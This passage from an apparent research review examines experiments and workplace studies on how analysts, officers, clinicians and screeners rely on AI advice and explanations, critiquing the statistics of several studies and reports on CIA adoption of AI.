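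If the assistant picked the three reports at random, the odds that the convoy carried missiles become (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93 percent. If it would have quoted three such reports whenever it could find them, she has learned only that at least three of the ten reports point to missiles. The chance of that is 99.8 percent if the convoy carried missiles and 62 percent if it didn't, so the odds are about 1.6 to 1 and the probability of missiles is 62 percent. If she then reads the other seven reports and they all point the other way, the probability of missiles falls to 3 percent.

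The same three quotations could accompany "very likely", "likely" or "almost no chance" on the ICD 203 scale, and checking them against the originals would reveal no errors. The analyst has to know how the assistant selected the reports to choose between the three terms. To find out, she needs either the software's search log or the other seven reports.

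## Experiments with analysts, officers and clinicians

Most participants in the experiments above were online workers, students or other laypeople. Professionals know their subject better, so they might reject bad advice that laypeople accept. But trained military crews have both rejected correct information from their systems and acted on incorrect information. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) reports that a Patriot missile system in the Iraq war mistook allied jets for enemy aircraft and its operators approved the attack. Two cases can't show how often professionals make such mistakes, or whether explanations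 would have helped.

### Counting sedans and spelling mistakes

Hood (2023) ran the experiments closest to intelligence work and reported them in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph he wrote as a research fellow at the National Intelligence University. In the first of two experiments with professionals, he recruited 75 imagery analysts to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images, which also contained similar-looking hatchbacks and two-door cars. Two other analysts had established the correct counts beforehand. The 47 who finished averaged about eight years' experience.

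Hood told participants that an AI agent would also count the sedans, using six statistical models. One group saw only its answer, such as "4". The other group saw what he calls a "high explainability" display, a table with a column for each model. The rows gave coefficients for features such as length, shadow and angle, and scores for how well each model fitted the data. Participants learned to pick the model with the lowest scores on two standard measures of fit. In the example he showed them, the six models' estimates were 7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24, and the second model had the lowest scores, so the advice was again 4.

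Hood simulated the AI by drawing its advice at random from a range centred on the correct count, so the advice was right on average but could be badly wrong on any one image.

In the second experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors from NGA, the imagery agency, counted spelling and grammatical mistakes in passages of text. They all learned about both displays, then half could choose one and Hood assigned one to the others.

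| Task and display | Average distance from the correct count | Average distance from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sedans, single number | 6.06 | 6.01 |
| Sedans, six-model table | 3.94 | 5.01 |
| Text, single number, no choice | 4.83 | 3.95 |
| Text, six-model table, no choice | 3.04 | 3.52 |
| Text, single number, chosen | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Text, six-model table, chosen | 3.46 | 3.56 |

Hood uses the first column to measure accuracy and the second to measure reliance. Smaller numbers mean greater accuracy or reliance. Analysts who saw the six-model table counted the sedans significantly more accurately (p = 0.03) but did not rely on the advice significantly more (p = 0.26). The text experiment had the same pattern when participants could not choose the display.

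The monograph overstates the improvement in the sedan task. It gives an effect size of 3.35 standard deviations, which would mean that the two groups hardly overlapped. This figure seems to come from dividing the difference by the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, instead of the standard deviation. The reported test result implies an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is still substantial.

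### Is a table of models an explanation?

The six-model table is an explanation in the broad sense because it shows why the system preferred one model to the other five. But it doesn't show which cars that model counted, so an analyst who doubts the answer can't check it against the image. She could if the display drew a box around each sedan.

The numbers in the example are also inconsistent. One of the two measures of fit, the Akaike information criterion, is a measure of misfit plus a penalty for complexity, so it should not be smaller than the misfit. The table lists both, and the criterion is smaller for four of the six models. Few analysts would notice this, but it is further evidence that the display could not have helped anyone better understand how the AI counted cars.

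The table did contain one useful fact, that the models disagreed. An analyst who sees only a count of 4 can't tell how uncertain it is, but if she sees 4 alongside 24 and 26, she has good reason to count the cars carefully herself. Hood's results may therefore be better evidence for the value of showing disagreement than for the value of explaining a model.

### What could have raised accuracy

If participants became more accurate without relying more on the AI, something else must have helped them. Hood suggests that they worked harder, which is possible, although he also reports that people who could choose their display spent no more time on the task than those who could not.

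His measure of reliance can't settle the question because it is partly a measure of accuracy. Suppose an image contains 20 sedans, and the AI advises 16 half the time and 24 the other half. An analyst who ignores the advice and always answers 20 will be 4 away from it every time. One who ignores it and always answers 30 will be 14 or 6 away, an average of 10. By his measure, the first analyst seems to rely on the AI much more, although both ignored its advice.

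Answers closer to the advice than to the correct count are a better clue that people copied the advice, because someone who ignores this kind of random advice will, on average, be at least as far from it as from the correct count. Participants who could get only the single number were closer to the advice in both experiments, very slightly with the sedans (6.01 against 6.06) and more clearly with the text (3.95 against 4.83). Those who could get only the six-model table were closer to the correct count.

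This suggests that the table made people rely less on the AI, and that they became more accurate because they stopped copying random numbers. Hood did not test this comparison, and chance could easily account for it, since only 14 people finished with each display in the no-choice half of the text experiment. But lower reliance would explain the rise in accuracy even if nobody learned anything from the coefficients.

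None of the groups worked without the AI, so we can't tell whether the table made analysts more accurate than they would have been alone or the single number made them less accurate. The AI's errors were also random, so there was no error boundary to learn. The experiments can show that a display affects accuracy, but not that it helps professionals tell right advice from wrong.

### The effect of choice

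Hood's results don't support his conclusion that professionals are more accurate when they can choose their display, whichever one they choose. Overall, having a choice had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.15). Participants who chose the single number did better than those who had to use it (3.35 against 4.83), but those who chose the table did slightly worse than those who had to use it (3.46 against 3.04).

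Unequal dropout makes even this comparison doubtful. Of the 62 participants given a choice of display, 55 finished, compared with 28 of the 62 given no choice. Those who finished without a choice may have been unusually conscientious, which would inflate the accuracy of the no-choice groups.

The difference in completion is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is a good reason to offer analysts a choice if the aim is to keep them using a tool. However, about two-thirds of those given a choice picked the single number, and people who had to use that format were the least accurate.

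### Conflicting findings on reliance and dislike

The monograph's list of key findings conflicts with its own table of hypotheses.

| Question | Key findings | Table of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Did people say they relied more on the AI when they saw the six-model table? | Yes | No, the opposite |
| Did people dislike the AI more when they saw it? | Yes | No, they disliked it less |

In the sedan experiment, participants rated their own reliance slightly lower with the six-model table than with the single number (3.35 against 3.72 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.06), which agrees with the table of hypotheses. In the text experiment, the overall averages also show lower reliance with the six-model table (3.30 against 3.90), but the four group averages in the same appendix show higher reliance with it. Combining the group averages gives exactly the same two numbers with the labels reversed,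 so one set of labels must be wrong. The main text also mistakenly prints these two ratings as the accuracy results.

Hood gives no averages for dislike, only a regression on the sedan data, which shows that people disliked the AI less with whichever display they said they relied on more. If the labels in that experiment are correct, that display was the single number, and people disliked the AI more with the six-model table. Without the original data, the monograph is not reliable evidence of which display analysts prefer.

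### People who were told they were experts

Hood also advises managers to consider how they distribute experts among teams, because the AI influenced non-experts more. This advice comes from an earlier pair of experiments that involved no analysts. Online workers played film producers, who looked at fake posters and decided whether to make the films, with recommendations from an AI called Artemis. Hood first gave them a quiz with tips that were either relevant or useless, which led some to rate themselves as experts and others as novices.

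Artemis gave its recommendations either in words ("likely") or as a percentage. Self-rated novices accepted more recommendations when the format changed between the practice round and the real one. In the first experiment, with 103 people, Hood calls the combined effect of expertise and format significant but reports p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test statistic he prints would give p of about 0.046, so one of the two numbers is wrong.

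A second experiment, with 157 people, gave almost the same test statistic, this time with p = 0.046. But novices who saw the format change did not accept significantly more recommendations than "experts" who also saw it (p = 0.31). Passing a five-question quiz is also very different from having years of practice, as Hood acknowledges. The experiments are weak evidence about confident laypeople and give managers almost no information about senior analysts.

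### A scorecard based on tradecraft

Professional standards might protect analysts better if developers built them into the software. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) rates an AI system from "poor" to "excellent" on each of the nine standards in ICD 203. A group from a 2019 exchange programme between government and the private sector devised it, according to *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), which presents a design method based on the scorecard. In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021), Blasch, Sung and Nguyen used it to rate systems from published research. This illustrates the scorecard but doesn't test whether people make better decisions with systems that score higher.

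Salehi and colleagues tested this with two tools, building one version of each to score well and another to score badly. The first tool compared a traveller's identity photograph with a live picture and indicated whether they showed the same person. Its high-scoring version added a confidence percentage, a check for expired documents and details of the training data. In the experiment, 146 airport security officers judged 80 pairs of faces, half of them deliberately difficult, and recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's.

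The second tool summarised and grouped documents. Twenty-three intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used it to investigate a terrorist threat in a fictional city. Some of the documents were red herrings. The analysts wrote 250-word reports, which four researchers graded against the known answer.

| Measure | Faces: high-scoring / low-scoring version | Documents: high-scoring / low-scoring version |
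|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total, out of 36 | 26.5 / 21.0 (p < 0.001) | 27.8 / 19.9 (p = 0.002) |
| Trust, first questionnaire | 4.62 / 4.18 (p = 0.02) | 5.11 / 4.42 (p = 0.12) |
| Trust, second questionnaire | 4.26 / 4.00 (p = 0.19) | 4.57 / 3.73 (p = 0.14) |
| Performance | 77% / 75% correct (p = 0.10) | 2.82 / 3.33 for the report (p = 0.51) |

The effect on trust was modest. The better version significantly raised officers' trust on one of two questionnaires. The analysts' trust rose more, but with 23 people neither overall increase was significant. Salehi and colleagues put more weight on a strong correlation between individuals' scorecard ratings of a tool and their trust in it. But the same people filled in all the questionnaires, one after another, so anyone who liked the tool would probably have rated it highly on each of them.

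Neither tool's better version significantly improved performance. Officers took about two seconds longer on each pair of faces with the better version, and the analysts' reports were, if anything, slightly worse. The face-matching AI was right on about 60 percent of difficult pairs and more than 95 percent of easy ones, so it would have scored about 78 percent alone. Officers scored 75 to 77 percent with its help, so there was no sign of complementary performance.

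One of the scorecard's nine ratings is for accuracy. Officers rated the better version of the face-matching tool significantly higher on this, 2.82 against 2.42 out of 4, although both versions ran the same algorithm. Each question came with a description of the version's features, so some officers may have been rating how much information about accuracy the display gave. Even so, an agency that treated these scores as measurements of the AI would conclude that the AI had improved when only the display had changed.

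*PADTHAI-MM* correctly describes the scorecard as one of the few tradecraft-based measures validated against established trust questionnaires. This validation shows only that people who score a system highly tend to trust it. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether trust matched the systems' performance. The scorecard seems useful as a list of features for developers to consider, but someone else would have to test whether those features improve decisions.

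### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment on a national security task, but their participants were not professionals. They surveyed 9,000 adults, using representative samples from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and samples of city-dwellers in China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice came with a statement about how thoroughly its source had been tested, but no reasons, so the experiment concerns reliance on unexplained advice.

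People with the least AI background were slightly inclined to distrust the AI, while those who knew a little more relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among people with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. A short introductory course on AI may therefore not make analysts more careful. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with real technical knowledge.

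Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. As future officers, the cadets were closer to professionals than the original participants were, but they lacked a career's experience. The researchers compared them with 702 participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and accuracy in practice rounds. When they counted only trials with wrong advice, their adjusted estimates were 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

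Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain this but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice, while the public scored 52 percent, about the same as guessing. The adjustment should account for some of that advantage. Cadets also took part three years later, for course credit, and may have cared more about identifying aircraft. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against lessons about AI as the explanation.

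The paper also reports that cadets rejected right advice about as often as the public did (44.4 percent of the time versus 45.1 percent). This comparison is probably misleading. The 702 members of the public each judged five easier aircraft and received AI advice on about four in nine, or roughly 1,560 trials in total. The analysis includes 1,592 trials, so it must cover nearly all those with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who was already right had no reason to change their answer, but would apparently be counted as rejecting right advice. The cadets may have been better than the public at accepting right advice too, but it's impossible to tell from these figures.

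Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent) as when they read that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). The statement made almost no difference to the public. Paying attention to test records is a good habit, but in this experiment the statement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer with this habit would therefore be easier to mislead if a supplier exaggerated its testing.

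### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical researchers can test professionals on cases with known diagnoses, which makes it easier to study a consistent fault in an AI system. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the chest X-ray had supposedly influenced the AI.

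| Help | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased model harmed clinicians' performance far more than the ordinary model improved it. The heat maps reduced that harm by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. Although a bias linked to age is a simple, consistent error boundary that should be easy to learn, the clinicians saw only a few cases and received no feedback. A clinician who noticed that a heat map highlighted an irrelevant area would still have had to work out that the model was responding to age.

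The result is strong evidence that clinical training doesn't reliably protect people from a biased system, even when the explanation contains clues to the bias. It is less informative about language models, whose explanations are easier to read than a heat map and can be wrong in more ways. The clinicians also judged written cases, whereas at a bedside they could have ordered another test but would have had less time to think.

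### What expertise protects against

The ability to answer a question without the AI is a professional's best protection against wrong advice. It probably helped the cadets, who could identify the aircraft, resist wrong advice about them. This ability is less protective when the AI presents plausible evidence for a wrong answer. In the bird experiment, experts abandoned most of their correct identifications when the AI's wrong advice came with photographs that matched it.

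Her ability also helps only if she can solve the cases the AI gets wrong. If snow confuses the airfield classifier but not the analyst, she might correct 18 of its 20 miscounts. If fog hides the aircraft from both of them, she might correct only 6.

Salehi and colleagues chose the difficult pairs, many of them siblings, because people find them hard to tell apart, and the AI was right on only about 60 percent of them. The security officers' experience was least useful on the pairs where the AI most needed correcting. An agency could test whether this is true of its own analysts by having them and the classifier count the objects in the same images separately, then checking how often the analysts are right when the classifier is wrong. Neither the analysts' years of service nor the classifier's overall accuracy would show this.

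## Evidence from workplaces

Workplaces have conditions that experiments usually leave out, such as competing tasks, a manager and months of practice with the same tool. But researchers studying workplaces can rarely choose who gets an AI system, and often can't tell who used it. The most informative workplace studies measure how accurate people's decisions were. Interviews show what people say they want from a system, and agencies' statements mainly show what the agencies plan to do. None of the evidence below compares analysts who saw an AI system's explanations with analysts who didn't, so it bears on explanations only indirectly.

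### Richer reports, slightly worse forecasts

Financial analysts are a useful comparison because they also write reports that combine many sources with a forecast, and company earnings soon show whether the forecast was right. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studied what happened after the data supplier FactSet launched Mercury, a set of tools that connects language models to its financial databases, in December 2023. Analysts can question Mercury in ordinary language and have it produce charts and presentation slides. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra for it.

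The researchers had no record of who used Mercury, so they checked whether each report cited FactSet as a source. They then compared changes after the launch in reports that cited FactSet with changes in other reports over the same period. Their sample, from January 2022 to October 2024, contains 46,853 report-company pairs from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25 percent to nearly 50 percent. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count the sources, topics and methods in each report.

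| Feature of the report | Change in FactSet reports, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Distinct sources | 26% more |
| Topics covered | 24% more |
| Analytical methods | 21% more |
| Publication within three days of an earnings announcement | More likely |
| Forecast accuracy relative to other analysts | 0.157 standard deviations lower |
| Extra trading in the company's shares around publication | 21% less |

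The accuracy score subtracts an analyst's error from the median error of everyone who forecast the same company's earnings in the previous 90 days, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those errors. Suppose the median error is 10 cents a share and the standard deviation is 5 cents. An analyst whose forecast is off by 8 cents scores (10 − 8)/5 = 0.4. If her score were 0.157 lower, her error would be about 0.8 cents larger.

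That loss is small, but it came with gains in richness. An editor who judged the reports by their sources, breadth and methods would have concluded that the analysts' work was improving. A reviewer who judges an intelligence report by its endnotes and alternatives could easily make the same mistake.

Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. Among analysts with lighter workloads, the loss was mostly not statistically significant. Xue and colleagues conclude that the tool supplied more information than busy people could verify and reconcile. For example, an analyst with an hour to check 19 sources has about three minutes for each. With 24 sources she has two and a half minutes for each, or 75 seconds if she has to spend half the hour on a second company.

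After the launch, the FactSet reports also contained more conflicting signals about future earnings, and reports with more of these signals tended to have less accurate forecasts. A report on a company whose prospects are unclear should include some conflicting signals, but the analyst still has to turn them into a single earnings forecast.

To test whether the information itself had become worse, the researchers trained a standard machine-learning program to forecast earnings from the signals in each report, the company's financial history and other analysts' recent forecasts. Its accuracy did not fall significantly for FactSet reports after the launch. This evidence is limited because the program could have forecast well from the financial history and other forecasts alone, even if the reports had become useless. A more direct test gives stronger support: the balance of positive and negative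 signals in the FactSet reports was not a significantly worse predictor of later earnings after the launch. The researchers also found no sign that the decline was greater in reports published soon after an earnings announcement, which counts against simple haste as the cause.

Using FactSet citations to identify exposure to Mercury is a bigger weakness. A report with more charts has more places to credit a data supplier, so richer reports may cite FactSet more often simply because they contain more charts. Reports citing FactSet were already richer than others before Mercury launched. However, the results were similar when the researchers classified whole teams or brokerages by whether they cited FactSet, and reports citing rival data suppliers showed no comparable change. These checks make the link with Mercury more plausible, but analysts still chose which supplier to use, and they may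 have used ChatGPT for some of the reports that did not cite FactSet.

By contrast, a study by Bertomeu and colleagues, which used Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT to examine Italian analysts' accuracy, suggests that the chatbot had been helping them. Xue and colleagues argue that a general chatbot saves time on routine tasks, whereas Mercury gives analysts more material to read. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but an intelligence agency could usefully ask whether an assistant saves analysts more time than they need to check its output.

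### Screeners with a faulty risk score

In an older case, professionals overruled a system that was wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

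A technical fault then fed wrong information into the tool, often by replacing a family's history with zeros. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. Researchers could not ethically have planted such errors in real cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with screeners' decisions in a dataset of 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

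The screeners paid attention to the tool. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent afterwards, although the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45 percent. But they didn't follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that carried the label and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They closed the other 43 percent of the mislabelled cases, even though each closure needed a supervisor's approval.

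Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. When the displayed score was too high, their decisions differed clearly from those on other cases only in the highest score range. They may have been more alert to the risk of missing a child who needed help than to the risk of investigating a family without cause.

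The corrected score is only the tool's own estimate, so a screener who agreed with it could still have been wrong. The decisions of the social workers who visited the families are a better test. In the same 11-to-15 range, they accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This suggests that the screeners had identified families who needed help. The number of such families they missed is unknown, because social workers didn't visit when a screener closed a call.

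The screeners had two other sources of information, the call and the county's records, which contained hundreds of items about the people involved. They had also done the job before the tool existed. A screener could have made the right decision without noticing that the score was wrong. One who heard something alarming on the phone, found an earlier removal in the records and gave the score only some weight would make decisions that followed the corrected score more closely than the displayed one. The study is good evidence for letting people keep independent information, but only weak evidence that the screeners understood where the tool failed.

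The tool gave no explanations, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think that explanations could have helped or harmed. A list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or screeners might have trusted the list and stopped reading the records. The second possibility is realistic, since in the fact-checking experiment that put documents beside an AI's verdict, explanations led people to open less of the evidence. Like the screeners, an intelligence analyst with an AI's summary of forty reports is protected against its errors only if she still opens some of the reports.

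### Skills that people may lose

De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether screeners who joined after the launch would correct the tool as well as those who had learned to work without it. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the Department of the Air Force. The study covers sense-making, particularly combining different kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. They warn that people may lose this skill as they adopt AI and recommend that the department plan for the loss, for example by building datasets that train analysts to recognise useful data for themselves.

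This is a warning about a possible loss of skill, not a measurement of one. An agency could measure any loss by regularly giving analysts some cases without the tool and tracking their accuracy. Their performance with the tool wouldn't reveal the loss until the tool failed and they could no longer correct it.

The RAND researchers also argue that analysts can and should anticipate how AI will fail, and that knowing the limits of its training data will help them. The airfield classifier, for example, miscounts bombers in snow. If its developers told the analyst that they had trained it almost entirely on summer images, she could suspect the problem before seeing a wrong count. Anticipating failures is much harder with a commercial language model, whose supplier may not disclose the training data.

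To address "tool fatigue", the researchers advise being selective and giving priority to AI tools that fit into existing work and require less training. Though they don't make this argument, being selective also matters for mental models, because an analyst with six assistants has six error boundaries to learn and less experience with each assistant.

### What analysts and their readers want explained

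The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, has published two reports on AI in intelligence analysis. The first, from 2022, drew on consultations about how people and machine learning could work together. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the report found that machine learning could help analysts sift and prioritise large amounts of data, but that much depended on the analyst's expertise. It also advised developers to understand analysts' working conditions.

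The second report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 participants, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned it. The researchers also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using results from an imaginary but technically plausible classifier.

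One interviewee said that, for analysts, an explainable language model has to cite its sources accurately so that they can verify the information. Another thought that a record of past uses would help analysts judge a model's accuracy. Both would help an analyst decide whether to accept an answer without knowing how a neural network works. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), which involved interviews with six experienced analysts, starts from the more demanding position that a system must explain its outputs and make its underlying processes transparent, so that a user can inspect its goals and constraints.

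The senior officials in the exercise wanted corroboration above all. They scrutinised the AI's findings much more than they normally would other intelligence, and all of them were uncomfortable with results from a model nobody could interpret. Only a minority asked for technical details such as how developers had trained and evaluated the model. The officials were generally more willing to believe that AI could identify an event than that it could determine the cause. They would have used its findings to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

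This caution seems sensible, provided the corroboration is independent. If a classifier flagged a group of social media accounts as foreign-run, a newspaper article based on the same accounts would add little evidence. But analysts might find the article more reassuring than they should, because it would be easier to understand than the classifier.

Participants generally agreed that most finished reports need only say that AI was used, because it is the analyst's job to account for its errors. One interviewee warned that details about a tool could lead readers to give it more weight and disregard other sources. Even a completely accurate explanation could have this effect.

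Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts summarize a model's technical record by its accuracy and past consistency, then combine the two into a single rating of "statistical confidence". Analysts would use this rating to inform the report's usual statements of likelihood and analytic confidence. This would spare readers a lot of detail, but it could also leave out the model's error boundary. A single rating for the airfield classifier, for example, would be too low for mornings with bare ground and far too high for mornings with snow. The analyst needs a separate rating for each condition, or at least a note that the classifier is less reliable in snow.

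These interviews show what people believed would reassure them, but not what improved their decisions. The exercise used an imaginary system, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because they knew they were being watched. The researchers also expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. That would be reasonable if officials had seen good test results, but familiarity alone doesn't make a system more accurate.

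### The CIA's AI "coworkers"

In a speech in Washington in April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency's planned AI would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but "won't do the thinking for our analysts" (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He expected CIA officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

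Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence product, so it is hard to separate drafting them from thinking. Using software to compare the product with tradecraft standards could be more useful, especially if it finds a missing source description, but a product could pass and still contain an unsound judgment.

Ellis also revealed that the CIA had used AI to produce an intelligence report for the first time. Press accounts differ on what this means:

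- Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate the report.
- The Decoder, relaying an article in Politico, calls the report "fully autonomous".
- Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that AI wrote it without human involvement.

None of the three accounts quotes Ellis's own words about the report, so they can't settle the matter. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says that humans would still be "looped into the process", but this refers to the planned coworkers. "Autonomous" could mean that no person wrote any of the report, although someone chose the question and checked the answer. It could also mean that nobody reviewed the report before it reached a reader, which would be a much bigger change. The accounts also don't establish whether the report contained a forecast or only summarised other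 material.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief goes further, claiming that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but it doesn't identify any. It also reports that Ellis said analysts were experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, which suggests that the CIA had not yet settled on a method. By then, according to Semafor, the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had been using AI for at least two years.

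Ellis said that the CIA wanted to use several AI suppliers so that no single company could restrict its work. This would also protect the agency if a supplier withdrew a model, but each time the model changed, analysts might have to learn again when it was likely to be wrong.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was more explicit about accepting risk. At an Amazon Web Services event on 30 June (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026), he said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026). He is right that waiting has risks too. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that analysts who don't use AI may miss important patterns in the growing volume of data.

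An agency can fix a problem only if it knows about it. Ellis's main figure was that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, which shows how much the agency is trying but not how well the projects work. The accounts of his speech give no error rates for analysts working with AI. Useful figures would include how often analysts accepted correct and incorrect AI output, and how accurate they were on similar work without AI.

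There is also little evidence on how analysts use a model's estimates of its own uncertainty. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, describes both this and the effect of such estimates on analysts' trust and reliance as still unclear in its plan for research on systems built on large general-purpose AI models. Agencies could start studying this with tasks such as translation and counting objects in images, where a second person can establish the right answer within days. They could hide a few cases with known answers in an analyst's normal queue and record whether the analyst corrects the AI's errors.
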